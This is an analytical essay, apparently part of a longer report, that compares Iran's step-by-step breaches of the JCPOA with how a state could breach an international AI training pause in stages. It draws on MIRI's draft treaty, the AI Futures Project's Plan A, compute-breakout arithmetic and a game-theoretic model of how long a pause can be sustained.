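Iran began enriching to 20 per cent at Fordow on 4 January 2021. The E3 replied in the *E3 foreign ministers' statement on JCPoA* (UK government, 2021) that this had "no credible civil justification". On 15 February Iran notified the IAEA that it would stop applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring measures, according to the American government's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, published by Iran Watch. It did so on 23 February.

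The next increase went beyond what the law specifically required. On 11 April an explosion damaged the Natanz plant, and Iran again blamed Israel. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 per cent. The IAEA (2021) verified on 17 April that production had begun, and Iran reported an enrichment level of 55.3 per cent that day. The law set only minimum steps, so Iran's leaders could still go further when they wanted to retaliate.

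Talks on restoring the deal had opened in Vienna earlier that month. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts seven rounds in 2021 and an eighth after that. The talks broke down in 2022. One difficulty was the IAEA's investigation of Iran's past nuclear work, which was unrelated to the five steps. Another was Iran's wish for a guarantee that a later American president would not leave the deal again. Zarif had raised that problem in January 2020, when he asked how long a "Trump deal" would last if the United States had already broken the one before it.

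Baker McKenzie's *The UK, France and Germany announce continuation of Iranian nuclear related sanctions* reports that the E3 kept in place a set of sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023. Their statement cited the European complaint of January 2020, which was still unresolved.

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States later joined the bombing. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to inspectors, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan the day the attack began. The E3 started snapback on 28 August, seven weeks before their right to use it expired, and UN sanctions returned a month later.

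The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reported that Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss a return to monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. Inspectors visited the power reactor at Bushehr in September, but Iran has not let them return to any of the sites bombed in 2025. They do not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is. Since the 2025 bombing they have also been unable to verify Iran's stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, though the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. Grossi, the agency's head, has said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

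### Whether the steps bought time

Iran's defenders can point out that UN sanctions stayed off for more than six years after the first step. The E3 complained but did not follow through, and in 2020 they took Iran's side against the United States in the Security Council. Crisis Group wrote in January 2020 that Iran's provocations had arguably achieved what patience had not, by making Washington willing to accept mediators and Iran's Gulf rivals more inclined to calm tensions.

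Some of that had little to do with uranium. An Emirati official told Crisis Group that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia could not stop attacks or respond to them, which is a reason to negotiate with a neighbour that has missiles and drones. The E3 would have had no grounds for a complaint if Iran had kept complying. The steps gained time only compared with harsher moves, such as leaving the deal or starting with 20 per cent enrichment.

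That comparison is still fair. Iranian officials told Crisis Group that the steps were partly meant for a domestic audience that wanted the government to respond to sanctions. If continued compliance was no longer politically possible by May 2019, small steps delayed the hardliners' programme for another 19 months. But nobody can be sure it was impossible, and the officials who said so had an interest in presenting their choice as the moderate one.

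The steps also gave Iran something to trade when talks opened in 2021, though its value is doubtful. Biden wanted to return to the deal anyway, and Iran would have been trading an end to its breaches for sanctions relief it had already been promised in 2015. By the time the talks began, Iran's strongest leverage was the 20 per cent uranium and the reduced inspections, both of which the law had required.

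### Europe and the United States

The main objection to the tactic is that Iran pressured governments that could not give it what it wanted. ECFR reported in late 2019 that most Iranians had come to see Europe as unable to meaningfully reward or punish Iran, and that the EU's political leverage in Tehran had probably never been weaker. But Iran was also trying to influence Washington. Crisis Group's Iranian sources wanted to show the US government that maximum pressure had harmful consequences, and Macron did carry Iran's demand to Trump. Pressuring an intermediary can make sense when the other government refuses to deal directly, as long as the intermediary has some influence over it.

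Iran lost European goodwill, but slowly. Erästö observes that during 2020 the E3 turned increasingly from regretting American sanctions to condemning Iran's breaches, but they also blocked the American snapback that year. The bigger break came later. According to Bourse & Bazaar, Iran's nuclear escalation, its sale of drones to Russia and its violent repression of protests had made INSTEX politically untenable by 2023. Only the nuclear escalation was related to the deal, and most of it came after January 2020.

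Iran's fifth step won no concession and provoked the complaint, which may have been the most lasting harm Iran suffered from the steps. Filing it committed the E3 to very little at the time, and they let the deadlines pass, but they could revive it whenever they chose. They used it to justify keeping sanctions in 2023, and it was part of their procedural basis for snapback in 2025.

American policy is the best explanation for why Iran received no oil or banking relief in 2019 and 2020. European refiners stopped buying Iranian oil when Washington cancelled its exemptions. In May 2019 the US Treasury warned the head of INSTEX that the company could lose access to the American financial system. Iran and France had agreed on the outline of the credit line when Hook refused the waivers. It is hard to see how a larger or better-timed nuclear step could have let Macron proceed without the waivers.

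But Washington's position was not completely fixed. Trump was interested in the French plan, but the attack on Saudi Arabia and the November protests made a deal less attractive to his administration. Pompeo said in September 2019 that the more Iran lashed out, the greater the pressure should be. American hostility also cannot explain the failure of 2022, when the US government wanted to restore the deal.

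### How much of the later escalation began in 2019

In February 2020 Iran had roughly enough low-enriched uranium for one bomb, if it enriched the material much further, and inspectors could visit its enrichment plants every day. By June 2025 it had enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for about ten bombs, and inspectors had been working with reduced access for four years. The five steps did not make that outcome inevitable. An assassination, a law that Rouhani opposed, sabotage at Natanz, failed negotiations and two changes of president in Washington all came between the two dates.

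Two of the steps made the later escalation easier. Iran started enriching to 20 per cent at Fordow, where it had resumed enrichment in November 2019. It produced its first 60 per cent uranium on the research lines at the Natanz pilot plant, using one cascade of IR-4 centrifuges and one of IR-6s. Its engineers had been gaining experience with both of these advanced models there since the September 2019 step, and 19 months later they used that experience to enrich far beyond any level Iran had threatened in 2019.

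The failure of the steps probably also helped the hardliners. ECFR found that many Iranians concluded from the collapse of the French plan that Rouhani's government had exaggerated Europe's ability to change American policy. A year later, parliament could argue that the government had tried small, adjustable steps and gained only one shipment of medicine. The harsher steps parliament ordered did not bring relief either. American sanctions were still in place at the end of 2021, according to Erästö, Fedchenko and Saalman in *Overview*.

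## How a member could resume restricted AI training in steps

Iran could break the nuclear deal one piece at a time because the deal set several separate limits. A dissatisfied member could do the same with an AI pause that combined a cap on training with reporting duties, limits on research and rights for inspectors. No such pause is in force between states, and the slowdown commitments discussed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) came from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Two published proposals show what states might agree to.

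### What the two proposals would restrict

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with three thresholds for training compute:

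- No member may carry out a training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP.
- No member may give a model that predates the agreement more than $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training, which the draft calls post-training.
- Before any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, a member must report its plans, open its code and data to review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

The cap is low by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed $10^{24}$. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and they describe all their numbers as guesses.

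The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips must be kept in a declared facility under continuous on-site verification. Members must update a register of these clusters at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips and may still use them to run existing models.

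Plan A is a scenario, not a treaty text. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) calls it a recommendation, "*not* a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Each country moves its chips into data centres that the other can audit, and the team thinks they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In the early 2030s the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, at the same rate for both. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Development towards superintelligence restarts around 2040.

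The team does not expect such a deal to be sturdy. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to be one of the authors estimates about a 50 per cent chance that the deal dissolves or degrades significantly before 2040, and about a 10 per cent chance that a secret project reaches expert level undetected. The 50 per cent estimate covers sudden withdrawal and slow neglect as well as staged breach, so it is not for Iran's tactics alone. Still, Alexander gives the risk of collapse as the main reason not to pause for too long, and cites the JCPOA, which by his count barely lasted two years.

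A member would have the most reason to apply pressure as the restart of training approached. One government might decide in 2037 that alignment was solved, while the other wanted five more years. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how governments would see each other's computing but includes no decision procedures. Without a vote to settle the disagreement, a government would have to find another way to change its partner's mind.

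### Five open steps

Neither proposal describes a member breaking the terms in stages. The sequence below applies Iran's pattern to the duties in Scher and colleagues' draft, starting with the step that looks mildest.

| Step | What the others would see | What the member could undo | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss a report | An overdue chip register or training plan | File it late | Very little, if inspectors stay |
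| Resume restricted research | An announcement, staff back in their old teams, whatever auditors learn | Close the teams | The methods learned |
| Train modestly above the cap | The run itself, on monitored chips | Delete or seal the weights | Lessons from the run, and possibly a copy |
| Continue a halted frontier run | A larger run, starting from saved weights | Go back to the saved weights | The same, plus anything the stronger model produced |
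| Exclude inspectors | Closed gates, then only power use, satellite images and informants | Let them back in | A gap in the record |

The reporting step resembles Iran's first step, when it renounced caps that it had not yet reached. A member could announce that it would not file its next chip register. Inspectors would still be counting chips on site, so the other members would lose little information and therefore feel little pressure. A stronger step would be to start a run of $5\times10^{23}$ FLOP without approval, which would break the approval procedure but stay within the legal size limit. Under Plan A, the equivalent would be to stop publishing. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists architectures and training methods among the things that frontier data centres would have to make public.

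Research would be much harder for the other members to measure, because it produces ideas rather than a material that inspectors can weigh, like uranium. Scher and colleagues rely on interviews, whistleblowers, checks on where researchers work, and auditors placed inside high-risk organisations. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and cite a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical. With so few people to track, the other members could probably confirm that a team had gone back to work, but they could not easily tell how far it had got. The member could prove its progress by publishing, but that would give the method to everyone else, including states outside the agreement.

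Some of the forbidden research would also damage the agreement itself. The draft restricts work on training a model across many small, scattered clusters, because success would let states train outside the monitored sites. A member that resumed this work, even with only a few people and chips, would threaten the inspectors' future ability to detect hidden training.

Training above the cap would be the most visible step and the easiest to calibrate. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the properties of a training run and its computing power among the claims that could be verified. Under the draft, inspectors could receive the training code in advance, keep cameras and power meters in the building, and rerun part of the work as a check. A member that let them stay could show that it had trained to $1.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP and no further, much as Iran could show that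 it was enriching only to 4.5 per cent.

The draft leaves less room for a small breach than the JCPOA did, at least on paper. It presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, however small the excess. Governments might not treat a breach 50% over the cap that way in practice. For months, the parties to the JCPOA did not treat Iran's breaches as the end of the deal.

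Continuing a halted run would be a much bigger step, because most of the work might already be done. If the pause stopped a company's planned run of $10^{26}$ FLOP at 80 per cent, finishing it would take another $2\times10^{25}$. The draft counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so the legal limit would probably be $10^{23}$, or half a per cent of the remaining compute. Its definitions leave unclear whether several post-training runs on one model count together. A member could exploit that by seeking approval for a series of smaller runs, though inspectors would have to sign off on each one above $10^{22}$.

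Excluding inspectors should be the last step, because during the earlier steps a member needs them to prove that it has stopped where it said it would. Without inspectors, other members could still find the data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate those with as few as 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. But it would be hard to tell from outside whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one, so other members would have to plan for the possibility that they were training a new one.

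### How fast the steps would go

The draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. Chips rarely achieve their rated speed in training, so suppose that a member has 10,000 of them and gets 40 per cent of it:

$$10{,}000 \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 4\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP a second}.$$

At that speed a run passes $10^{24}$ FLOP in about three days. If the member set a 60-day ultimatum, as Iran did, and kept training through it, it would perform about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, or twenty times the cap. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of chips.

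| H100 chips | Time to $10^{23}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Training compute in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 6 days | 60 days | $10^{24}$ |
| 1,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | $2\times10^{24}$ |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | $2\times10^{25}$ |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | $2\times10^{26}$ |

These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues' example of a 16-chip cluster uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed and would halve the times.

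Iran's programme moved far more slowly than an AI training run would. Iran took almost eight weeks to exceed its uranium cap by 1 per cent and about nine months to reach five times the cap. A member with 10,000 chips would pass the equivalent marks about three days and 15 days into a single run. Iran waited 60 days between steps, which gave the Europeans time to negotiate while little changed at Natanz. In an AI dispute, a modest breach could become a large one in that time unless the member stopped the chips.

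So a member that wanted to take small steps would have to limit itself. It could announce a stopping point, reach $1.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP in four and a half days, and let inspectors confirm for the rest of the 60 days that the chips had returned to permitted work. Or it could use fewer chips, since about 490 H100s would reach the cap on the sixtieth day. They would cost about $15 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues quote. Many states could afford that, but a run of that size would probably not impress anyone who already had a better model.

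Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in existence makes breakout time short. If the members scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that this was not clearly worth losing every useful AI service, and propose possible limits on annual chip production instead. Plan A, by contrast, lets computing power grow. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* discusses Tom Davidson's objection that this would build up "dry tinder", chips that governments could quickly use for forbidden research if the rules broke down. With a larger stock of chips, a state could get further in 60 days, so a 60-day interval between steps would be less like Iran's.

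### Why compute understates a step

A FLOP count measures the computation used to train a model, but not how good the training methods are, and those have been improving fast. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the yearly reduction at about sixfold. Scher and colleagues argue that limiting only computing power or only algorithms would let AI keep improving through the other.

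If progress continued at those rates for two years, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would produce a model that takes $9\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train today on the lower estimate, or $3.6\times10^{25}$ on the higher one. To keep capability from rising, the members would have to cut the cap to about $1.1\times10^{23}$ or $2.8\times10^{22}$ FLOP. This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as training.

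The effects of the research and training steps would therefore multiply. Six months of progress at the sixfold rate makes training about 2.4 times as efficient. A 60-day run of $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP would then match one of nearly $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP using the old methods, and even a run exactly at the cap would in effect exceed it. One member working alone would probably improve more slowly, since the estimates describe a whole industry running large experiments. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years' progress at the threefold rate.

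Training compute also doesn't measure the computation a model uses after it is trained. Some models, such as OpenAI's o-series, do better when they use more computation on each answer, and Scher and colleagues treat the o-series as an early sign that limits on training may come to matter less. A member could make its existing models more useful in this way, and the training record would not show it.

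### Weights and methods

In principle, the member could return to compliance by deleting the trained model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. This would be quicker than diluting uranium but harder for others to verify. Shipping uranium abroad removes it from the country, whereas inspectors who watch an operator erase weights from one disk cannot tell whether copies remain on others.

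Whether the other members could trust that a model had been erased would depend heavily on where it was trained. Alexander describes Plan A's data centres as having such slow outside connections that sending the weights out would take decades, with guards searching people for storage devices. If a member did its forbidden training in such a data centre, watched by foreign auditors, the others could reasonably believe that the copy they saw erased was the only one. They might prefer to have the weights sealed instead of erased, for example by encrypting them and dividing the key between several governments. The member could then recover the weights if the others broke their side of a settlement, the kind of protection Iran wanted and never got.

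Even if a member honestly deleted a model it had trained, it would still have the code, data and chips, and could repeat a three-day run in three days. Iran, by comparison, would have needed more than four months to replace the surplus uranium it held in February 2020. For the smaller training steps, then, the other members would gain hardly anything from the deletion itself, and most of the value of a return to compliance would come from restoring the controls on the chips. Deleting the result of a 60-day run would set the member back more, though its second attempt would probably go better than the first.

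Methods cannot be deleted, because the engineers would remember which changes to the architecture or the data had worked, as Iran's engineers knew which centrifuges broke down. Much of this knowledge would be easier to use than the Iranians' was, because a better training recipe needs no new factory and other people could apply it on any suitable chips they could get.

A stronger model may also produce work that remains after the member deletes it, such as a month's worth of code or experiment designs. Scher and colleagues warn that once an AI can automate a substantial part of AI research, controlling training is not enough and governments also have to control what existing models do. Finishing a frontier run would therefore be a fairly reversible step if the member sealed the weights the same day, but not if it ran the model for a few weeks first.

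Restarting research looks mild because it needs no giant data centre and breaks no numerical limit, yet it may be the least reversible of the five steps. A training run slightly above the cap looks like open defiance, but its effects might be mostly gone a month later. An irreversible step gives a member more leverage as a threat than once it is taken, so a member that cared about its leverage would do better to threaten the research and carry out the training run. However, it might find it easier to defend, at home and abroad, restarting the research and only threatening the training run.

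Letting each side watch the other's research would stop a breaching member from gaining a private lead, but it would also spread discoveries that nobody could take back. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. The reply was that if someone then discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it and could each use it in secret.

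### Who controls the chips

A member can take the training steps only if it has chips it can run without permission. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the large powers would have such chips. Their data centres stay on their own territory, mostly in private hands, and foreign inspectors can refuse approval but have no obvious way to stop an operator who goes ahead. The draft mentions equipment that would let the coalition's Executive Council switch chips off remotely. But the Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so either could apparently block an order against itself, a protection smaller states would lack.

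States without many chips could also practise graduated noncompliance, by helping others to train. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of those chips. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could relax its controls on sales of these products a little at a time.

Under Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours, each side would control kill switches for the computing power the other built after the deal, and could destroy it if the deal broke down. A member could then safely use only its older chips for a forbidden run, and they would be a shrinking share of the total. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan would also place Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia as if those countries were merely convenient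 locations. The host country would be a serious obstacle for a member planning a breach, since Beijing, for example, could not continue a halted run in Canada unless the Canadians kept the power on.

A joint frontier project would remove most of these steps. If the members owned the chips in common and no single government could unlock the weights, a dissatisfied member could not train at all, so it could not begin by slightly exceeding the cap. It could still withhold money, staff or electricity. If the site was on its territory, it could also seize the building, but that would be a single abrupt act rather than a gradual step.

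Within a single project, management would decide when to stop and restart training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that both technical staff and leaders be able to trigger an emergency pause, and it includes formal channels for dissent. A member that disagreed with a pause would have to argue its case through those channels.

Even under common ownership, researchers seconded to the project would go home knowing its methods, and their governments could put them back to work on the forbidden questions. Governments would probably keep some chips outside the project for hospitals, companies and armed forces. With those researchers and chips, a member could still take the research step and train a new model above the cap. It could not continue the halted frontier run, because it would not have the weights.

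## Whether the other members would give way

Iran asked the other parties to keep their promises. If they had delivered the oil sales and banking it wanted, it could have returned to its limits and restored the deal. But a member that resumes AI training to end a pause wants the rule itself removed, so the others cannot restore the pause by giving it what it wants.

The other members could still get something in return for giving way. In an orderly joint restart, all members would begin training on the same date, under common safety rules and with inspectors in place. The member that had broken the pause would seal or delete what it had trained and give up its head start.

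This demand also makes the steps easier to take. Enriching uranium did not itself let Iran sell oil, but a member that wants to train models gets what it wants by training them. By Fearon's reasoning, steps that require so little sacrifice are weak evidence of a member's resolve. The member would also be tempted to keep training after a settlement, which makes its promise to stop harder to believe.

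It would be better placed than Iran in one respect, though, because the United States and China could end a pause themselves, whereas the Europeans could not lift American sanctions however hard Iran pressed them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for changes to the training thresholds after the agreement takes effect.

### What the others would lose by agreeing

In the simple model of Iran's tactic, pressure can work only if

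$$C < (1-r)(V-W).$$

Here $V$ is what the other members think the intact agreement is worth, $W$ is what they would have left if it collapsed, $C$ is what they lose by conceding, and $r$ is the share of the damage that can't be reversed. As before, $V$ is 10 and $W$ is 4.

If the others think that ending the pause is as bad as its collapse, then $C$ is 6, the same as $V-W$, and no step of any size can work. They would lose as much by giving way as by refusing. If an orderly joint restart is worth 7 to them, $C$ is only 3, and the tactic can work as long as the irreversible share is under half. More generally, if a joint restart is worth $J$, the condition becomes

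$$r < \frac{J-W}{V-W}.$$

The tactic therefore depends on how much better an orderly restart is than a disorderly one, and governments could disagree about that. A government that mainly fears losing a race would strongly prefer an orderly restart, because a common start would protect its position, while one that mainly fears misaligned superintelligence would see little difference, since either restart could end in disaster.

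The member could also demand less than an end to the pause. The table shows what the model implies for five demands. The costs are illustrative, and the last column assumes that the breach is fully reversible and that a breach of size 1 costs the others 12.

| Demand | Cost to the others ($C$) | Irreversible share must be below | Breach must be larger than |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the pause with no common rules | 6 | no share works | no size works |
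| Orderly joint restart | 3 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 5% of compute for capability research | 2 | 2/3 | 0.17 |
| Triple the training cap | 1 | 5/6 | 0.08 |
| Set a review date | 0.5 | 11/12 | 0.04 |

A review date looks like the easiest concession for the other members because it commits nobody to a restart. It would also fill a gap in Scher and colleagues' draft, which does not say exactly when the restrictions should end. They suggest possible conditions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, established agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A dissatisfied member could reasonably ask for a date by which the others must say whether those conditions have been met.

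Tripling the cap would have about the same effect as one year of progress in training methods, at the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues use. Letting companies spend even a small share of their compute on making models more capable would be a larger concession than it sounds. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that American companies spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. At full speed, companies might spend 50 per cent on that work. If progress rises with the square root of research compute, as in one recent economic model, cutting the share from 50 to 5 per cent would still leave about a third of the speed.

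Small demands can also lead to larger ones. If the others think that granting a review date would create a 50 per cent chance of a later joint restart, in which they would lose 3, they should put their expected loss from granting it at 2 (0.5 from the review date itself plus half of 3). Iran's demand hardly changed in eight months, but a member that openly wants the pause to end could not easily promise to ask for nothing more than a review date.

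### Gan's model of a pause

How much pressure a step creates depends on how long the others can safely wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. It tracks capability from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would cover that distance in 18 months.

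The follower advances through its own research and by picking up methods from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower keeps advancing, but it has less and less left to copy. When its own research adds $a$ a month and copying closes a share $\delta$ of the gap $G$ each month, its catch-up time is

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right).$$

The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap if copying at first contributes about four times as much as its own research. Gan takes the gap and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

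When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips, and Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work would therefore catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 after two. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart, and in Gan's main example the leader restarts immediately.

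Monitoring has to deter a secret advance within that window. Gan gives each country 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out unopposed gets 3.2, and one that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the advance in time, the other country restarts and both fall back to 1.0. A country will therefore comply if the chance of detection within the window is at least 32 per cent. With an average of $m$ findings a month and a window of $w$ months, this requires

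$$mw \ge \ln\frac{3.2-1.0}{2.5-1.0} \approx 0.383.$$

Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff by $27m$. Neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing, so $m$ can be at most about 0.056. Both requirements can be met only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
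|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the two countries can no longer sustain the pause. That date moves to month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, and to month 14.8 if the leader needs a month to restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, they cannot sustain the pause even at the start. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the more useful result is that a pause can become harder to keep even when neither country has broken it.

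### What changes when the steps are open

Gan's model covers a different kind of breach from graduated noncompliance, in which a member breaches publicly and offers to stop. In the model, the country that advances does so secretly and cannot stop until the game ends, and the two sides never renegotiate.

Gan's condition for the leader to keep its lead shows why publicity matters. Let $D$ be the delay before the leader detects the advance, $\ell$ the time it needs to restart, and $R$ the time left in the agreed pause. The leader is still ahead when it restarts if

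$$\min(D+\ell,\;R) < T.$$

If the follower secretly advanced a year into a two-year pause, it would catch up in 8.61 months, so it would succeed if the leader took ten months to detect the advance. If the follower announces the step, the detection delay $D$ is zero, and the leader would keep its lead even two years into a longer pause if it could restart within 5.74 months.

The leader could therefore wait to see whether the follower stopped. If the follower set 60-day deadlines, as Iran did, and trained at full speed throughout, a leader that could restart at once could let six deadlines pass at the start of the pause, four after one year, and only two after two years. Because the leader has no urgent reason to end the agreement or to concede, an early step is safer but gives the follower less leverage.

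An announcement removes the detection delay only for what the member announces. A member could declare a small run and hide a larger one, so the others would still need monitoring to confirm that it had stopped.

A follower that returns to compliance but keeps its gains is also closer to the leader than before. If it trains at full speed for two months, beginning a year into the pause, its catch-up time is then 6.61 months, below the 6.89 that the pause requires in Gan's example. Without the step, the pause could have lasted almost five months longer. If the follower gave up all its gains, its catch-up time would be about eight months and the pause could continue.

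If two members have the same capability, catch-up time is zero. Either one takes the lead as soon as it advances, so even an immediate response comes too late. Gan then asks how large a lead would have to be to matter. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the two countries can sustain the pause until month 12.4. If six months is enough, they can never sustain it. Advance notice would be especially valuable here, because a member that could restart within 60 days could begin training on the same day as the one that gave notice.

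This case matters for Plan A. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the plan would bring China close to the United States in compute and let it catch up in algorithms by requiring companies to publish their research.

### Why they might concede

Some of the other members may not want to keep the pause. In every member state, companies with restricted chips would gain from a restart, and a public step by one government would give them an argument to use with their own governments. Forethought points out that presidents change and popular support may fade, and that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips. Some governments might privately want to restart but not want to go first. They would lose nothing by giving way, since the member that moved first would take the blame.

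Fear of a race would also help the member. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than take that risk to protect its position, so its threat to restart is not believable for the first 6.1 months. After that, safety research has lowered the risk enough for the leader to accept a race. A follower could therefore train early without much fear that the leader would do the same, and the leader might prefer to negotiate a joint restart while it was still ahead.

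The longer the pause lasts, the worse its collapse may be. Forethought calculates that compute under Plan A would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It estimates that a rapid run-up to superintelligence would go 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040, so one that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

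In the bargaining model, a worse collapse makes a concession more attractive. If $W$ falls from 4 to 1, the tactic can work with an irreversible share of up to two-thirds instead of half. But an orderly restart would use the same chips and might be more dangerous too. If the restart's value also falls, from 7 to 5, the limit drops to four-ninths, slightly below the original half.

The member could make a settlement easier by stopping where it had said it would and letting inspectors seal the weights, which would give the others better evidence that it would keep a bargain. The others might not find its pressure unusual. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees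 to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Replying to criticism of this scene, a co-author said that governments would have to settle such disputes case by case. If disputes were settled that way, a limited training run could become another way of bargaining.

### Why they might refuse

The other members could restart their own training instead of conceding. The AI Futures Project expects a similar response from countries that regulate AI separately. It suggests that the United States could accept more risk if China accelerated, and speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. A matching restart denies the first member a lead and makes everyone less safe. In Gan's payoffs, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both advance.

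A follower would have the most to fear from provoking the leader to restart. In Gan's model, a follower's research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date, so it could fall further behind. A leader that wanted to end the pause would be in a much stronger position, because the follower could restart too but could not keep up.

Whether a matching restart deters the dissatisfied member also depends on what that member wants. Gan assumes that both countries prefer a pause to a race. A member that had come to prefer even a race to the pause would not mind if the others restarted. It would still have a reason to proceed in steps, because it would like an orderly restart better than either. If the others ranked the pause first, an orderly restart second and a race last, and believed that the member would never return to the pause, they should choose the orderly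 restart. This is the most favourable case for the tactic, but it works only if the member can convince the others that the pause cannot continue, and a bluffing member would make the same claim.

A member's offer to return to compliance would be weaker if it kept the knowledge it had gained. The irreversible share might be well under half for a short training run under inspection, but it could be close to 1 for resumed research, which is too high for any of the demands in the table. Forethought adds that Plan A's research transparency would give companies a growing stock of published methods that regulators had banned. A member that began using them could make a large jump almost immediately, so even its first step might not be small.

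Other members might also mistake a limited step for the beginning of a full breakout. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts AI with nuclear missiles, which radar can detect after launch. No instrument gives such a clear signal that an AI project has become dangerous, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. If a run-up to superintelligence could take two weeks, governments could not wait 60 days to see whether a member stopped where it had promised to. Friedman warns that data centres built to be easy to destroy could tempt a government to seize or destroy them during a false alarm.

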